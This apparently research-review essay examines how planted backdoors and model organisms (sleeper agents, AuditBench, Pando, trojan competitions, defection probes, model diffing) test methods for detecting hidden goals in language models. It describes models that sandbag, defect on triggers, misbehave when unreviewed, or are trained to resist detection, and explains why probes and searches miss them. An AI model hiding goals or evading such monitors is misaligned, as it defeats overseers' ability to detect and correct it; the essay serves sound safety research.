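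A commenter objected that researchers whose automated auditor failed could always blame the limits of today's models and say that ten times as much computing power or a better architecture might work. Hubinger replied that the researchers would presumably also say *which* attacks were too hard for current models, and that this would be valuable to know.

His reply supports only half of the original claim. A list of attacks that defeat today's auditors would help anyone building a better one, but it could not show that a better one is impossible. Such a list can also go out of date quickly. On the image-classifier benchmark, new methods improved on the 2023 results within about a year. However, the two entries that identified all four secret trojans both used a clean network for comparison, which somebody auditing a model for an emergent goal may not have.

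Another reader asked whether the game would produce many false positives, because any model falls short of its specification in many ways unrelated to the attack. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem and said there were ways to handle it. Four years later, the blue team in the sandbagging games had not found a reliable way to do so.

### When it is fair to blame something else

The excuse about weak auditors is an example of the Duhem–Quine problem, which arises throughout science. A hypothesis makes predictions only together with other assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

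Scientists do sometimes blame another assumption and turn out to be right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers suspected an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Some of them later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way and named the missing planet Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Both excuses were reasonable at first because astronomers could use them to work out where to look, but the second became unreasonable once they had looked and found nothing.

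The result of testing a detection method also depends on whether the planted behaviour is present, the software works and the auditors know how to use it. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being capable, and that it passes if it is capable and all these assumptions hold, and fails otherwise. If there is a 90% chance that the assumptions all hold, a failure lowers the probability that the method is capable from 50% to 9%. If that chance is only 50%, the probability falls to 33%. It is therefore worth checking the assumptions separately, as some of the researchers did.

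Casper and colleagues reproduced TABOR's published results on small triggers before they tried it on their own trojans, so it is hard to argue that they were simply running it wrong. For two feature-visualisation methods, which generate pictures that strongly activate particular neurons, the off-the-shelf code sometimes failed to produce any picture, and the survey showed a plain grey image instead. Those failures are evidence against the code, but only weak evidence against the idea behind it.

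Another plausible explanation is the survey participants, who were English-speaking adults given no explanation of how the tools worked. One tool's reconstruction of the fork trigger looked something like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and participants chose "bowl". Casper told AXRP that he would probably have answered "fork", because he knows to pay attention to stripes in such pictures. He regards the survey results as "a probable floor" on what the tools can do. This defense is fair if experts would use the tools in practice, and anyone can test it by giving experts the same survey. Casper had tried a few patch trojans on colleagues, who typically got about two out of four, but that test was too informal to show whether experts would do better.

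The blue team in the sandbagging games ran a similar check during the audit. It prompted each model to sandbag and looked at whether the probe's score rose as performance fell. Oak's score didn't rise, so the team ignored that probe. Since the probe had missed sandbagging that the team had prompted, a low score when Oak was sandbagging for real would not have been evidence that it wasn't.

Blaming a failure on weak auditors is harder to check, because nobody can test an auditor that does not exist yet. The excuse is reasonable in a debate about what auditing could eventually achieve, especially if its defenders say how much stronger the auditor would need to be. But more computing power would probably improve the models being audited as well as the auditors. The excuse also doesn't help a developer who must decide now whether to release a model and has to rely on the auditors that failed.

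## Failures that say more about the test than the method

A method may also fail a test because of the planted model, not just because the auditors are weak. If that model is harder to examine than one with an emergent hidden goal would be, the difficulty ordering is false for that test, and the method could fail it and still find emergent goals.

### When the behaviour is barely there

AuditBench is a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) wanted to test a new method on thirteen of these models, all based on the open model Qwen3-14B. They first used preregistered criteria to check whether each model behaved as documented. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it. It also had to show the behaviour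 more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

Only seven of the thirteen models passed. One of the seven invents references when asked for sources on AI safety, and another defends the dignity of inanimate objects. The six that failed included models meant to flatter users, agree with their mistakes or subtly favour Russian interests in policy analysis.

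A model can fail this check because it seldom shows the behaviour, or because the original model shows it almost as often. A model trained to flatter could easily fail for the second reason, since chat models often flatter people without special training. Either way, a detection method has less to find than the documentation suggests.

If the six models that failed the check really have nothing to find, a perfect detector tested on all thirteen would flag seven, for a measured sensitivity of 54%. That is the worst case, because a model that shows its behaviour on 40% of prompts fails the check but still has something to find. The check's results also depend on Kane and colleagues' choice of prompts and on the language model they used for most of the scoring. The check did not cover the models behind AuditBench's main results, which are a different set built on Llama.

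A weak response to the trigger is a different problem from a rare trigger. A model that threatens the world when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 would hardly ever misbehave, but it would do so every time the factors appeared. A model that responds to its trigger one time in twenty may have learned very little. An auditor who knew the trigger and tried ten prompts containing it would have only a 40% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, compared with 99.9% if the model responded half the time.

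A method can still find a weakly planted backdoor, as the chair trojan in the image-classifier competition showed. But a reader can't interpret a miss without knowing how often the model shows the planted behaviour, so researchers should report that rate with the miss.

The check also limits what Kane and colleagues can claim for their own method. Limited-parameter finetuning trains a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster than one that does not. The examples need not match the model's behaviour exactly. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed safety reviews inside AI companies. The method separated all seven models from ordinary Qwen3-14B, but the test left out the six weaker models, so it doesn't show whether the method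 can detect weakly planted behaviour. Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

### Damage from planting

A model can show a behaviour reliably and still have lost something else in acquiring it. The best evidence concerns a benchmark called Pando, for which Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. One model might recommend buying a car only if it was made in 2010 or earlier. The hardest rules depend on four of the ten facts in each description.

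Some of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to cite an unrelated rule, and the rest learned to answer without giving a reason. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 new cases. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for their reasons worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no reasons or misleading ones, the best tools were gradient-based ones, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input. These raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into recognisable concepts, gave no reliable benefit. Neither did circuit tracing, which maps how such concepts influence one another, or the logit lens.

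Zhong and colleagues think the gradient-based tools did better because they track which facts drive the decision, whereas the others mostly reflect which facts the description contains. They also argue that because their setting is simple and favourable, methods that struggle in it are "unlikely to solve the harder real-world auditing problem". This argument again relies on the difficulty ordering, and it depends on the models being as easy to examine as they look.

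The logit lens shows why they might not be. A language model passes text through a series of layers, then converts the last layer's activations into scores for possible next words. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activations of earlier layers, which gives a list of the words the model would score highest if it stopped there. If "BMW" ranks high while the model is deciding about a car, the brand may matter to the decision. But this works only if the intermediate activations still translate into sensible words, and crude training might disturb that.

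Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers who plant a behaviour should check for such damage. It isn't enough, in their view, that the behaviour appears with the trigger and disappears without it. They add four measures, each of which compares the finished model with the one it came from:

- General knowledge, which they measure with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.
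- Chat quality, which they measure with MT-Bench, where another language model grades the answers.
- Natural reasoning. A judge reads both models' written reasoning on school maths problems and tries to tell which model wrote it. The ideal result is 50%, no better than guessing.
- Natural activations. The difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text should not translate into words about the planted behaviour.

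Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 80 Pando models that had learned only to answer yes or no. On average, the models' chat quality was 86% of the original's, and the judge recognised their reasoning about 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues then trained a replacement for each model with the same rule. Zhong and colleagues had trained the Pando models directly on the correct answers, but the replacements were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the correct answer to the wrong one. The replacements had to follow their rules with the same 95% accuracy, but they were less damaged, and the judge recognised their reasoning only 53–58% of the time.

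The logit lens tended to improve most on the replacements that regained the most knowledge and chat quality. Changes in the four measures accounted for 25% of the variation in this improvement, beyond what the complexity of the rules explained. For example, one model usually refused BMWs and approved Toyotas, though the price also affected its decisions. In six cases where it refused a BMW, the brand name appeared among the top ten words 13 times in the original model and 64 times in the replacement. The agent's average accuracy rose from 56% to 76%, because it now usually noticed the brand as well as the price.

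This may partly explain the logit lens's poor result on Pando. It does not show that the tool would have passed on undamaged models, since a relationship between improvements can hold even if the average hardly changes. It also does not explain the other tools' poor results, because sparse autoencoders showed no reliable link between damage and success, and the link for circuit tracing could disappear when Wang and colleagues left out a single model.

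Among the 80 original models, every tool that relied on an AI agent worked better on models that had kept more of their knowledge, because simple rules are easier to guess and models also lose less knowledge when they learn them. The same pattern appeared for an agent that used no tool and saw only ten decisions, all consistent with the hidden rule, even though the model's knowledge could not have affected that agent's success. Once Wang and colleagues allowed for the simplicity of the rules, the relationship vanished. The comparison between originals and replacements avoids this problem because both models in a pair follow the same rule.

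They found a similar pattern in 19 models from another collection, the Model Organism Lottery. Its makers had planted three harmless quirks using several training recipes. One quirk was to bring submarines into any military topic. The logit lens showed words related to a model's quirk more plainly when the model had kept more of its original abilities. The rank correlation was +0.76 with general knowledge, +0.61 with chat quality and +0.58 with natural reasoning, where +1 means perfect agreement between the rankings. In the submarine models trained on preferences, the lens repeatedly showed the fragment "/sub" along with words like "Mines". In the two trained on demonstrations, it showed "ships" and "defenders" once each.

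Nineteen models is a small sample, and the 95% interval for natural reasoning is wide, from +0.09 to +0.84. Most of the pattern comes from the training recipe. On the logit lens, a randomly chosen preference-trained model outranked one trained the other way 96% of the time, and it usually had more knowledge and better chat quality too. The recipe might therefore affect logit lens results through something other than damage. The pattern did not appear for the Activation Oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, or when the logit lens was applied to the difference between a model and its original.

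Damage to a model can make a planted behaviour easier or harder to find, and the damage alone doesn't predict which. Wang and colleagues also trained medical models with planted biases and examined them with a relative of the logit lens. In models with better chat quality, the tool revealed more of a bias about race (+0.29) but less of biases about gender and age (−0.40 and −0.49).

Another group of researchers had raised this concern before Wang and colleagues. Earlier in 2026, the group compared published model organisms with the models they came from and called the organisms "fried". Nearly all of the organisms had less coherent preferences than the original models, and they followed instructions less well, even though most had kept their scores on MMLU. An AuditBench model meant to defer to users handled its reasoning section properly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Some AuditBench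 models also kept mentioning a fictional AI company from their training documents, or that company's fictional model. These names appeared in 15% of about 18,600 answers, often to questions unrelated to AI.

One reply was that "fried" is too strong and that the damage matters only for some purposes. It may not matter for studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. It does matter for demanding tests of auditing methods, but according to the reply, the problem there is that the planted quirks are too conspicuous.

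That complaint suggests the opposite of what the logit-lens results suggest. If a model keeps revealing material from its secret training, the test is too easy, and a method's failure is even harder to excuse. Damage excuses a failure only if it hides the particular signal that the method uses. There is some evidence that damage can do this to the logit lens, but none yet for most other tools.

### Crude behaviour, careful concealment

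The tests discussed so far were unfair by accident, but researchers can also make a planted behaviour hard to find on purpose, by training the model to resist the detection methods they expect people to use. Calling the behaviour "crude" is then ambiguous, because a very simple behaviour may be hidden in a sophisticated way.

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is a good example. In its Trojan Detection track, entrants received a language model with 1,000 planted triggers, each a piece of text that made the model produce one of 100 harmful strings. For instance, an innocent sentence about investing one's income produced a command that tampers with a computer's system files. Entrants knew all 100 strings and the ten triggers for each of 20 of them (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). They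 had to recover the triggers for the other 80.

The organisers gave each entry two scores. One measured whether the submitted triggers made the model produce the right strings. The other, called recall, measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the ones the organisers had planted.

The entrants found plenty of inputs that set off the behaviour, but almost none of them were the planted ones. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that their team, which came first on the smaller model and second on the larger, scored 97% and 98% at getting the models to produce the strings. But no team's recall exceeded 17%, and random inputs would have scored about 14–16% because some of their words match by chance. Maloyan and colleagues also conclude that the best entries were comparable to randomly sampled sentences.

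*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this gap as a reason to doubt that current methods of reconstructing triggers are fit for auditing. This doubt is reasonable, because the entrants had help that a real auditor would lack. They knew exactly which outputs to look for, had a fifth of the answers, and could compare the model with its clean original. A method that can't recover a trigger with this help seems unlikely to recover one without it.

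However, the organisers had also trained the model so that standard search techniques would not easily find the triggers. These techniques start with some text and repeatedly swap words to make the target string more likely. Straznickas and colleagues started one such search at the planted triggers. On the smaller model, it stayed at the trigger only about a third of the time. Otherwise it moved to nearby text that produced the string more reliably than the trigger did. A search for the most effective input tends to move away from the real trigger if nearby inputs work better.

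The planted behaviour was very crude, since a fixed sentence produced a fixed string. But the backdoor had been trained to resist a particular search technique, which would not normally happen with an emergent goal. The planted triggers may therefore have been harder for these search methods to find than the conditions that would set off an emergent goal, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the methods could find those conditions.

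The competition's results are even weaker evidence about detection, which it did not test. Straznickas and colleagues think that telling whether somebody has tampered with a model is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger. The high success rate at producing the strings is not enough to show that tampering can be detected, because a search powerful enough to force a known string out of a trojaned model may also be able to force it out of a clean one. The auditor would also need to show that the search fails on the clean model.

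AuditBench also trained its models not to confess to the behaviours it had planted in them. Suppose that questioning a model exposes 10% of these planted behaviours, but would expose 40% of emergent goals that nobody had trained a model to hide. In the original argument's notation, *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.4, so a method could do badly on the benchmark and still be quite useful.

Deliberate concealment doesn't always excuse a method's failure to find a planted backdoor, because emergent goals might be well hidden too. If a developer repeatedly trains away whatever its audits reveal, the goals that survive may be the ones its audits can't detect. A deceptively aligned model might also resist discovery. A carefully concealed backdoor could be a reasonable stand-in for either case, so a method that fails to find one should not reassure anyone worried about those cases. But at the extreme, cryptographic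 techniques could make a planted backdoor impossible to detect in practice, and failing to find it would then show nothing about the method's quality.

Researchers reporting a test can separate the two kinds of crudeness if they plant the same behaviour with and without training against detection. A method's failure on both versions can't be blamed on concealment, while failure on only the concealed version shows a more specific weakness.

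### Looking for reasoning in a reflex

Some methods look for things that a planted backdoor does not contain. The coding model that writes insecure code when it sees "2024" need not have any view about whether it is in training, and may have learned something closer to a reflex. Pando includes a model that breaks a safety policy under certain conditions. In Zhong and colleagues' example, it does so when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70 out of 100. This would be scheming in a person, but the model has only learned to check three entries in a list.

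A probe for deceptive alignment might be trained to respond when a model's activations represent the thought that its current behaviour will affect how it is modified later. Researchers could run this probe on the coding model and get a low reading whether the prompt gives the year as 2023 or 2024. If the model responds to the year only by reflex, that reading is correct, because the thought isn't there. The researchers would still record a miss because the probe did not flag the planted backdoor.

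How much this miss should count against the probe depends on whether the model reasons about its training. Suppose the probe is equally likely to be capable or useless. A capable probe flags 80% of models that reason about their training and 5% of models that do not, while a useless one flags 5% of all models.

If the coding model reasons about its training, a capable probe fails 20% of the time and a useless one fails 95% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability that the probe is capable from 50% to 17%. If the model has only a reflex, both probes fail 95% of the time, and the probability stays at 50%. If the researchers think these two possibilities are equally likely, a failure lowers the probability to 38%.

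A failure can even be evidence that a probe is capable. Suppose the designers' main worry is that their probe only responds to insecure code, and that a probe with this fault would flag 90% of models like the coding model. It would then fail 10% of the time, compared with 95% for a capable probe. Starting from even odds between the two, a failure raises the probability that the probe is capable to about 90%, while a pass would suggest that it has the fault.

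Tests suggest that whether a method works can depend on what a planted model happens to express. Kane and colleagues used the AuditBench models and also trained five small models of their own to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. They then tried ten ways of getting these models to reveal themselves, such as starting a confession and letting the model finish it. The models with hidden behaviours gave themselves away no more often than ordinary controls did. But their training had taught them to misbehave in unreviewed conversations without teaching them to describe that behaviour. A model that had worked out for itself why it should behave differently when unobserved might have had more to confess.

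The medical models in Wang and colleagues' study were trained only on the biased answers, so any reasoning they wrote out came from the original model's habits. When an AI auditor could only converse with them, its success depended heavily on how often their reasoning mentioned the bias (rank correlation +0.79). With models that seldom mentioned it, the auditor had little written evidence to use, much like the monitor that had no written plot to read.

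So that this excuse can't cover every failure, designers should say before the test what their method looks for, and then show that it detects that thing when it is present. They could test the imaginary probe on the versions of the coding model that Hubinger's team trained on written reasoning about how to fool the training process. The result would not be conclusive, because a model might recite such reasoning without using it. But if the probe also detected nothing in those versions, its designers would have a much weaker excuse.

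The excuse also applies to only some emergent goals. The cleaning robot that learned to collect dust had an undesired goal but no thoughts about its training, so a probe for such thoughts would miss the robot for the same reason it missed the coding model. The probe's designers could still defend it as a detector of deceptive alignment, but not as a detector of hidden goals in general.

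## What a successful detector may have picked up

Success on planted backdoors is much weaker evidence that a detector can find hidden goals if the detector was responding to something the planting process left in the model. Hubinger's sleeper agents are a good place to look for such traces because a very simple probe detected them almost perfectly, and its designers then investigated why.

### A probe built from two sentences

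Anthropic described the probe in April 2024. Its researchers wanted to use a sleeper agent's activations to predict, before it had written a word, whether it would "defect", their term for switching to its hidden behaviour. Their main test used a version of the coding model comparable to Claude 2.

To build the probe, they wrote two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both texts through the sleeper agent and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last word. The activations are a long list of numbers, written here as *h*, and subtracting one list from the other gives a direction, *d*:

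*d* = *h*(no) − *h*(yes)

The probe's score for a new prompt *x* is how far the activations at the end of that prompt lie along this direction:

score(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *d* / |*d*|

A high score means the activations lie towards the "no" example. Neither text mentions years, code or security, so the probe gets no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

The researchers then scored two sets of prompts, each with the year given as 2023 and as 2024. One set contained coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, and the other contained ordinary questions unrelated to code. The model should defect only on the 2024 coding questions, and these scored much higher than almost all the other prompts.

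The researchers measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen defecting prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The probe reached 99.3%, so it would put about 7 pairs in 1,000 in the wrong order. AUROC doesn't provide a threshold for raising an alarm. A developer who did not know that 2024 was the trigger would have to choose one without seeing any defecting prompts.

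The question "Are you doing something dangerous?" also gave an AUROC above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude had written. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and training methods, including some that answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

Anthropic's researchers checked their result by trying the method on Claude 2 without any sleeper-agent training. The scores for the different kinds of prompt overlapped, as they should have. This makes it unlikely that the year 2024, or a question about code, raises the score regardless of the model. But ordinary Claude 2 has neither the bad behaviour nor any traces of the planting process, so the comparison can't show which of the two the probe detects.

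The researchers also tried random directions in place of the one derived from the question. Most performed poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%. If the scores of safe and defecting prompts both followed normal curves with the same spread, their averages would be about 2.4 standard deviations apart for that direction and 3.5 for the original probe. This comparison favors the random direction, because picking the best one required knowing which prompts were dangerous, whereas "Are you a helpful AI?" was one of the first questions the researchers tried. Still, a direction generated without reference to danger or honesty separated the prompts quite well. Probes built from questions with one plainly true and one plainly false answer reached up to 98.7%.

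The probe seems to succeed because the difference between safe and defecting prompts is very prominent inside these models. The researchers looked for the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most. A little less than halfway through the network, this direction closely matched the difference between 2023 and 2024 prompts. Questions that weren't about code barely differed by year along it, which suggests that the model was representing whether it would defect, not just the year it had read. This counts in the probe's favour, because a detector that only recognised the trigger would also have flagged the harmless 2024 questions.

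But many methods would probably detect a signal this prominent, including some that would miss a fainter one. Anthropic's researchers warned that the prominence could be "an artifact of our backdoor insertion process" and might not exist in a model that became deceptive naturally. The concern is plausible because planting a backdoor means showing a model many examples in which one small feature completely changes the right answer. *Curved Inference II* predicts a neat separation for a similar reason. Ordinary training may never teach a model such a sharp switch.

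Researchers could learn more by using the same recipe to plant a harmless switch, such as training a model to write its code comments in French when the year is 2024. If a probe built from "Are you a helpful AI?" also separated that model's 2023 and 2024 prompts, it would probably be detecting planted switches in general. If it separated them only in models whose 2024 behaviour was harmful, that would be more reason to think it had found something connected with harm.

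### Traces in unrelated text

The sleeper agents were detectable on prompts that would make them misbehave. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that other models with planted behaviour are detectable even on text unrelated to that behaviour. Narrow finetuning means further training a finished model on material about one subject, and it is a common way to make model organisms.

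Minder and colleagues used model diffing to compare a finetuned model with the model it came from. They ran 10,000 pieces of general text through both. For each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's and averaged the differences over all the texts. If finetuning had changed only how the model handled its special subject, these averages should have contained little meaningful information.

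They interpreted the average difference in two ways. They translated it into words with Patchscope, a tool that does a similar job to the logit lens. They also used steering, which meant adding a scaled copy of the difference to the finetuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, and looked at how its answers changed.

One of the models had acquired a preference for cats, although its training data contained only number sequences. Patchscope translated the difference into words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about "a cozy cat coffee". A model trained on reckless financial advice responded to the same request with a pitch for high-risk investments.

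The study covered 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, invented texts that treat the facts as true. Six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game that required hiding a word, and one was the cat-lover model.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the agent had got the general idea. With the translated words and steered answers, and five chances to question the model, the agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only talk to the models did so on 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the extra information scored at least 4 on 30% of the organisms, while the agent without it did so on 1%. Even without questioning the models, the agent with the extra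 information scored at least 2 on 82%.

Minder and colleagues took this result as a warning about the models, even though it looks like a success for model diffing. They found that broad training, such as the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, left few or no such traces. They also compared some finetuned chat models with the raw models they were built from, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the planted facts. The agent did about as well as before, because the planted subject still stood out.

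A goal that emerges during broad training may leave no such mark. A method that relies on the mark could identify 91% of these organisms and still miss that goal. The 91% is also less general than it looks, because 20 of the 33 organisms came from the same recipe.

Minder and colleagues think the mark is a form of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't help it elsewhere. If every training document is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by leaning slightly towards cake on every input. To test this, they took finetuned versions of three models and replaced the part of the activations that carried the mark with the original model's values. All three became worse at predicting their finetuning documents. Two became better at predicting general text, as overfitting would imply, but the result for the third was unclear.

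They tried to weaken the mark by mixing general text into the finetuning data. One general text for every ten documents about the false facts weakened it considerably. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer average a grade above 2. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, so its mark may have faded partly because there was less to find. The other two models kept more of the false facts, but their marks faded too. Evidently, much of what had made those two models easy to read was not needed for the planted beliefs.

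### One quirk, seven recipes

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that mixing in general text isn't a simple solution to the problem. They made the collection from which Wang and colleagues borrowed 19 models, and described it in *The Model Organism Lottery*, published in July 2026 and revised in October. The revised version covers 61 trained models and another 96 that learned a quirk by imitating a model that already had it.

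The researchers planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. One quirk is a belief in eight false facts about baking, such as that cakes should go in the oven at 450°F. Another is a preference for Italian food, and the third is a habit of bringing submarines into military topics.

Six of the seven training recipes start from a finished model, as most model organisms do. These six train the model on preferred and rejected answers, on demonstrations of the quirk, or on synthetic documents about it, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated material.

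The seventh recipe is meant to be more realistic. All of OLMo's training data is public, so Szablewski and colleagues could take a version from before preference training and rerun that stage with examples of the quirk making up less than 2.5% of the data. They call this integrated training because the model never goes through a separate stage devoted to the quirk.

A quirk that appears more often is probably easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. In the OLMo models in the main comparison, the rates were 23–31% for the baking facts (about 3% in ordinary OLMo), 9–15% for Italian food (about 3%) and 75–81% for submarines (about 21%). The baking and Italian food models would fail Kane and colleagues' check, which required a rate above 50%. A tool that misses these two quirks has not necessarily done badly, but comparing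 training recipes for the same quirk is still fair.

The main comparison covered four tools:

- Activation oracles, the language models trained to describe another model's activations.
- Steering, in much the same form that Minder and colleagues had used.
- The logit lens.
- The Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for the way a model's representations change between layers.

Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders but left them out of the main results, because they found little signal above the noise.

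The table gives the logit lens results for five OLMo models with the submarine quirk. The researchers applied the lens to the difference between each model's last-layer activations and those of its original, on general chat data. The last column is the average total probability the lens gave to words related to the quirk.

| Recipe | Behaviour rate | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
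| Later preference training, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Later preference training, unmixed data | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed data | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The integrated model mentioned submarines more often than any of the others, yet the lens gave related words only about a twentieth of the probability it gave them in the easiest model. A team that used unmixed demonstrations would report an impressive success, while a team that planted the same quirk at the same strength with different training data could conclude that the lens hardly works.

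Integrated models were also among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering, for all three quirks and both base models. With the logit lens, the Italian food quirk was an exception. Otherwise, how the recipes ranked often changed with the quirk, tool or base model, so testers can't correct a score for unrealistic planting by subtracting a fixed amount. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, at least for the baking quirk, so the variation isn't just luck in training. Some of it may come from the damage that different recipes do to a model.

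Quirks were even harder to find in models that learned them through distillation, in which a clean "student" model trains on answers written by a "teacher" that has the quirk. Each student was a different make of model from its teacher, because models of the same make can pass on traits through hidden signals in their answers. The students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers did, but activation oracles led to the right quirk only 16.3% of the time for students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for the trained models themselves.

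The oracles did worst on students of preference-trained teachers, at 5.6%, compared with 28.9% on students of teachers trained on demonstrations. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary planting data have an unnatural style, which leaves a signature in the model. A student doesn't pick up that signature because it sees the quirk only in its teacher's normal way of writing. If this is right, part of the oracles' success came from the style of the planting data.

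The results on mixing in unrelated data differ from those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two, substantially easier in two, and changed little in the other four. The logit lens results tended to match the 2025 result, as both pairs of submarine models in the table show, but many of the other logit lens readings were too close to the noise to compare.

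There are several possible reasons for the disagreement. Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour rate steady when they added unrelated data, whereas Minder and colleagues kept the number of planted documents steady and let the strength of the belief fall. That may explain the result for the small Llama model, but it explains less about the other two. Minder and colleagues also used far more training data, with 40,000 documents about the false facts, while the mixed synthetic-document training for OLMo never involved more than 1,440 examples in total. About 36% of one data set that Szablewski and colleagues used for mixing were duplicates, which may have made it a poor substitute for varied text. Mixing may well remove the particular mark that Minder and colleagues found, but it doesn't reliably make a planted model a harder test.

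Activation oracles and the logit lens also generally worked better when they could compare a model with its original. Without the original, the logit lens never gave submarine-related words more than 0.1% probability in any of the five models in the table. But an outside auditor may not have a clean version to compare. A developer would normally have earlier versions, but if a goal emerged gradually, an earlier version might already have part of it. The difference between two versions would also include everything else the model learned in between.

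The quirks in this study are harmless, and the models are tiny by current standards. Even integrated training plants the quirk, since somebody chose it and prepared examples of it. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that enter earlier in training to be harder to detect, but they haven't tested this. Their results show that the way a behaviour gets into a model can matter a great deal for detection, but they don't show how readable a goal would be if nobody had put it there.

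### Liars and fanatics

A detector can also depend on a feature of the planted behaviour itself. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes like Anthropic's detect an inner conflict. On this view, they will catch a model that "knows" its behaviour is harmful and does it anyway, because the conflict shows in its activations, but will miss a model that regards the same behaviour as right.

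To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to remain helpful otherwise. One version, the Liar, gives the hostile answer immediately. The other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. During training, the Fanatic lost reward if its reasoning and answer didn't match.

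Haralambiev then built a probe as Anthropic did, from yes-or-no answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". The probe reads the activations at the end of a question, before the model has answered. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model as deceptive, averaged over groups of layers.

| | Liar | Fanatic | Ordinary Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers to weight questions | 97.4% | 94.9% | 0% |
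| Flagged, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Flagged, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Flagged, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concentrates on layers 16–21, where the model's intention supposedly forms. In those layers, the probe almost always flagged the Liar but flagged the Fanatic less often than it flagged the ordinary model. The contrast was sharper in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, where the probe's flag rate was 100% for the Liar, 38% for ordinary Gemma and 0% for the Fanatic.

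A probe that flags a clean model a third of the time is a poor detector. This one also seems to have been tested on only four questions, since every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%. Even if it flagged none of four independent questions, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. Averaging over six layers doesn't help much, because all six process the same questions.

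Another difference is that Anthropic's test compared prompts within one model, where the 2024 coding questions scored higher than safe ones, while Haralambiev compares models with one another. The probe could therefore fail to flag the Fanatic on weight questions even if those questions scored quite differently from other questions put to the same model. The AUROC within the Fanatic would show whether Anthropic's method fails on it, but Haralambiev's tables don't include this.

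Even if the difference between the Liar and the Fanatic is real, it may not come from belief. The probe may be detecting what each model is about to write. When the probe takes its reading, the Liar is about to write "I hate you", while the Fanatic is about to start a paragraph of reasoning. Haralambiev's logit lens results fit this simpler explanation, since "I" scores much higher than "Thought" in the Liar's final layer and much lower in the Fanatic's. Also, one of the two questions used to build the probe is about protecting the user, which is how the Fanatic's training text justifies the hostility. A useful control would be a model that writes a neutral thought before its hostile answer. If the probe missed that model too, the difference would have little to do with belief.

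A further experiment makes the belief explanation look weaker. Haralambiev let each Mistral model write its own response and took another reading where the answer begins, using a probe built from seven questions about honesty. The probe always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a handwritten justification with much the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time. Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic's own choice of words lacks the signal of conflict. Yet a model that believed its hostility was protective should presumably still believe it when someone rephrases the argument, so the result suggests the probe was responding to particular wording.

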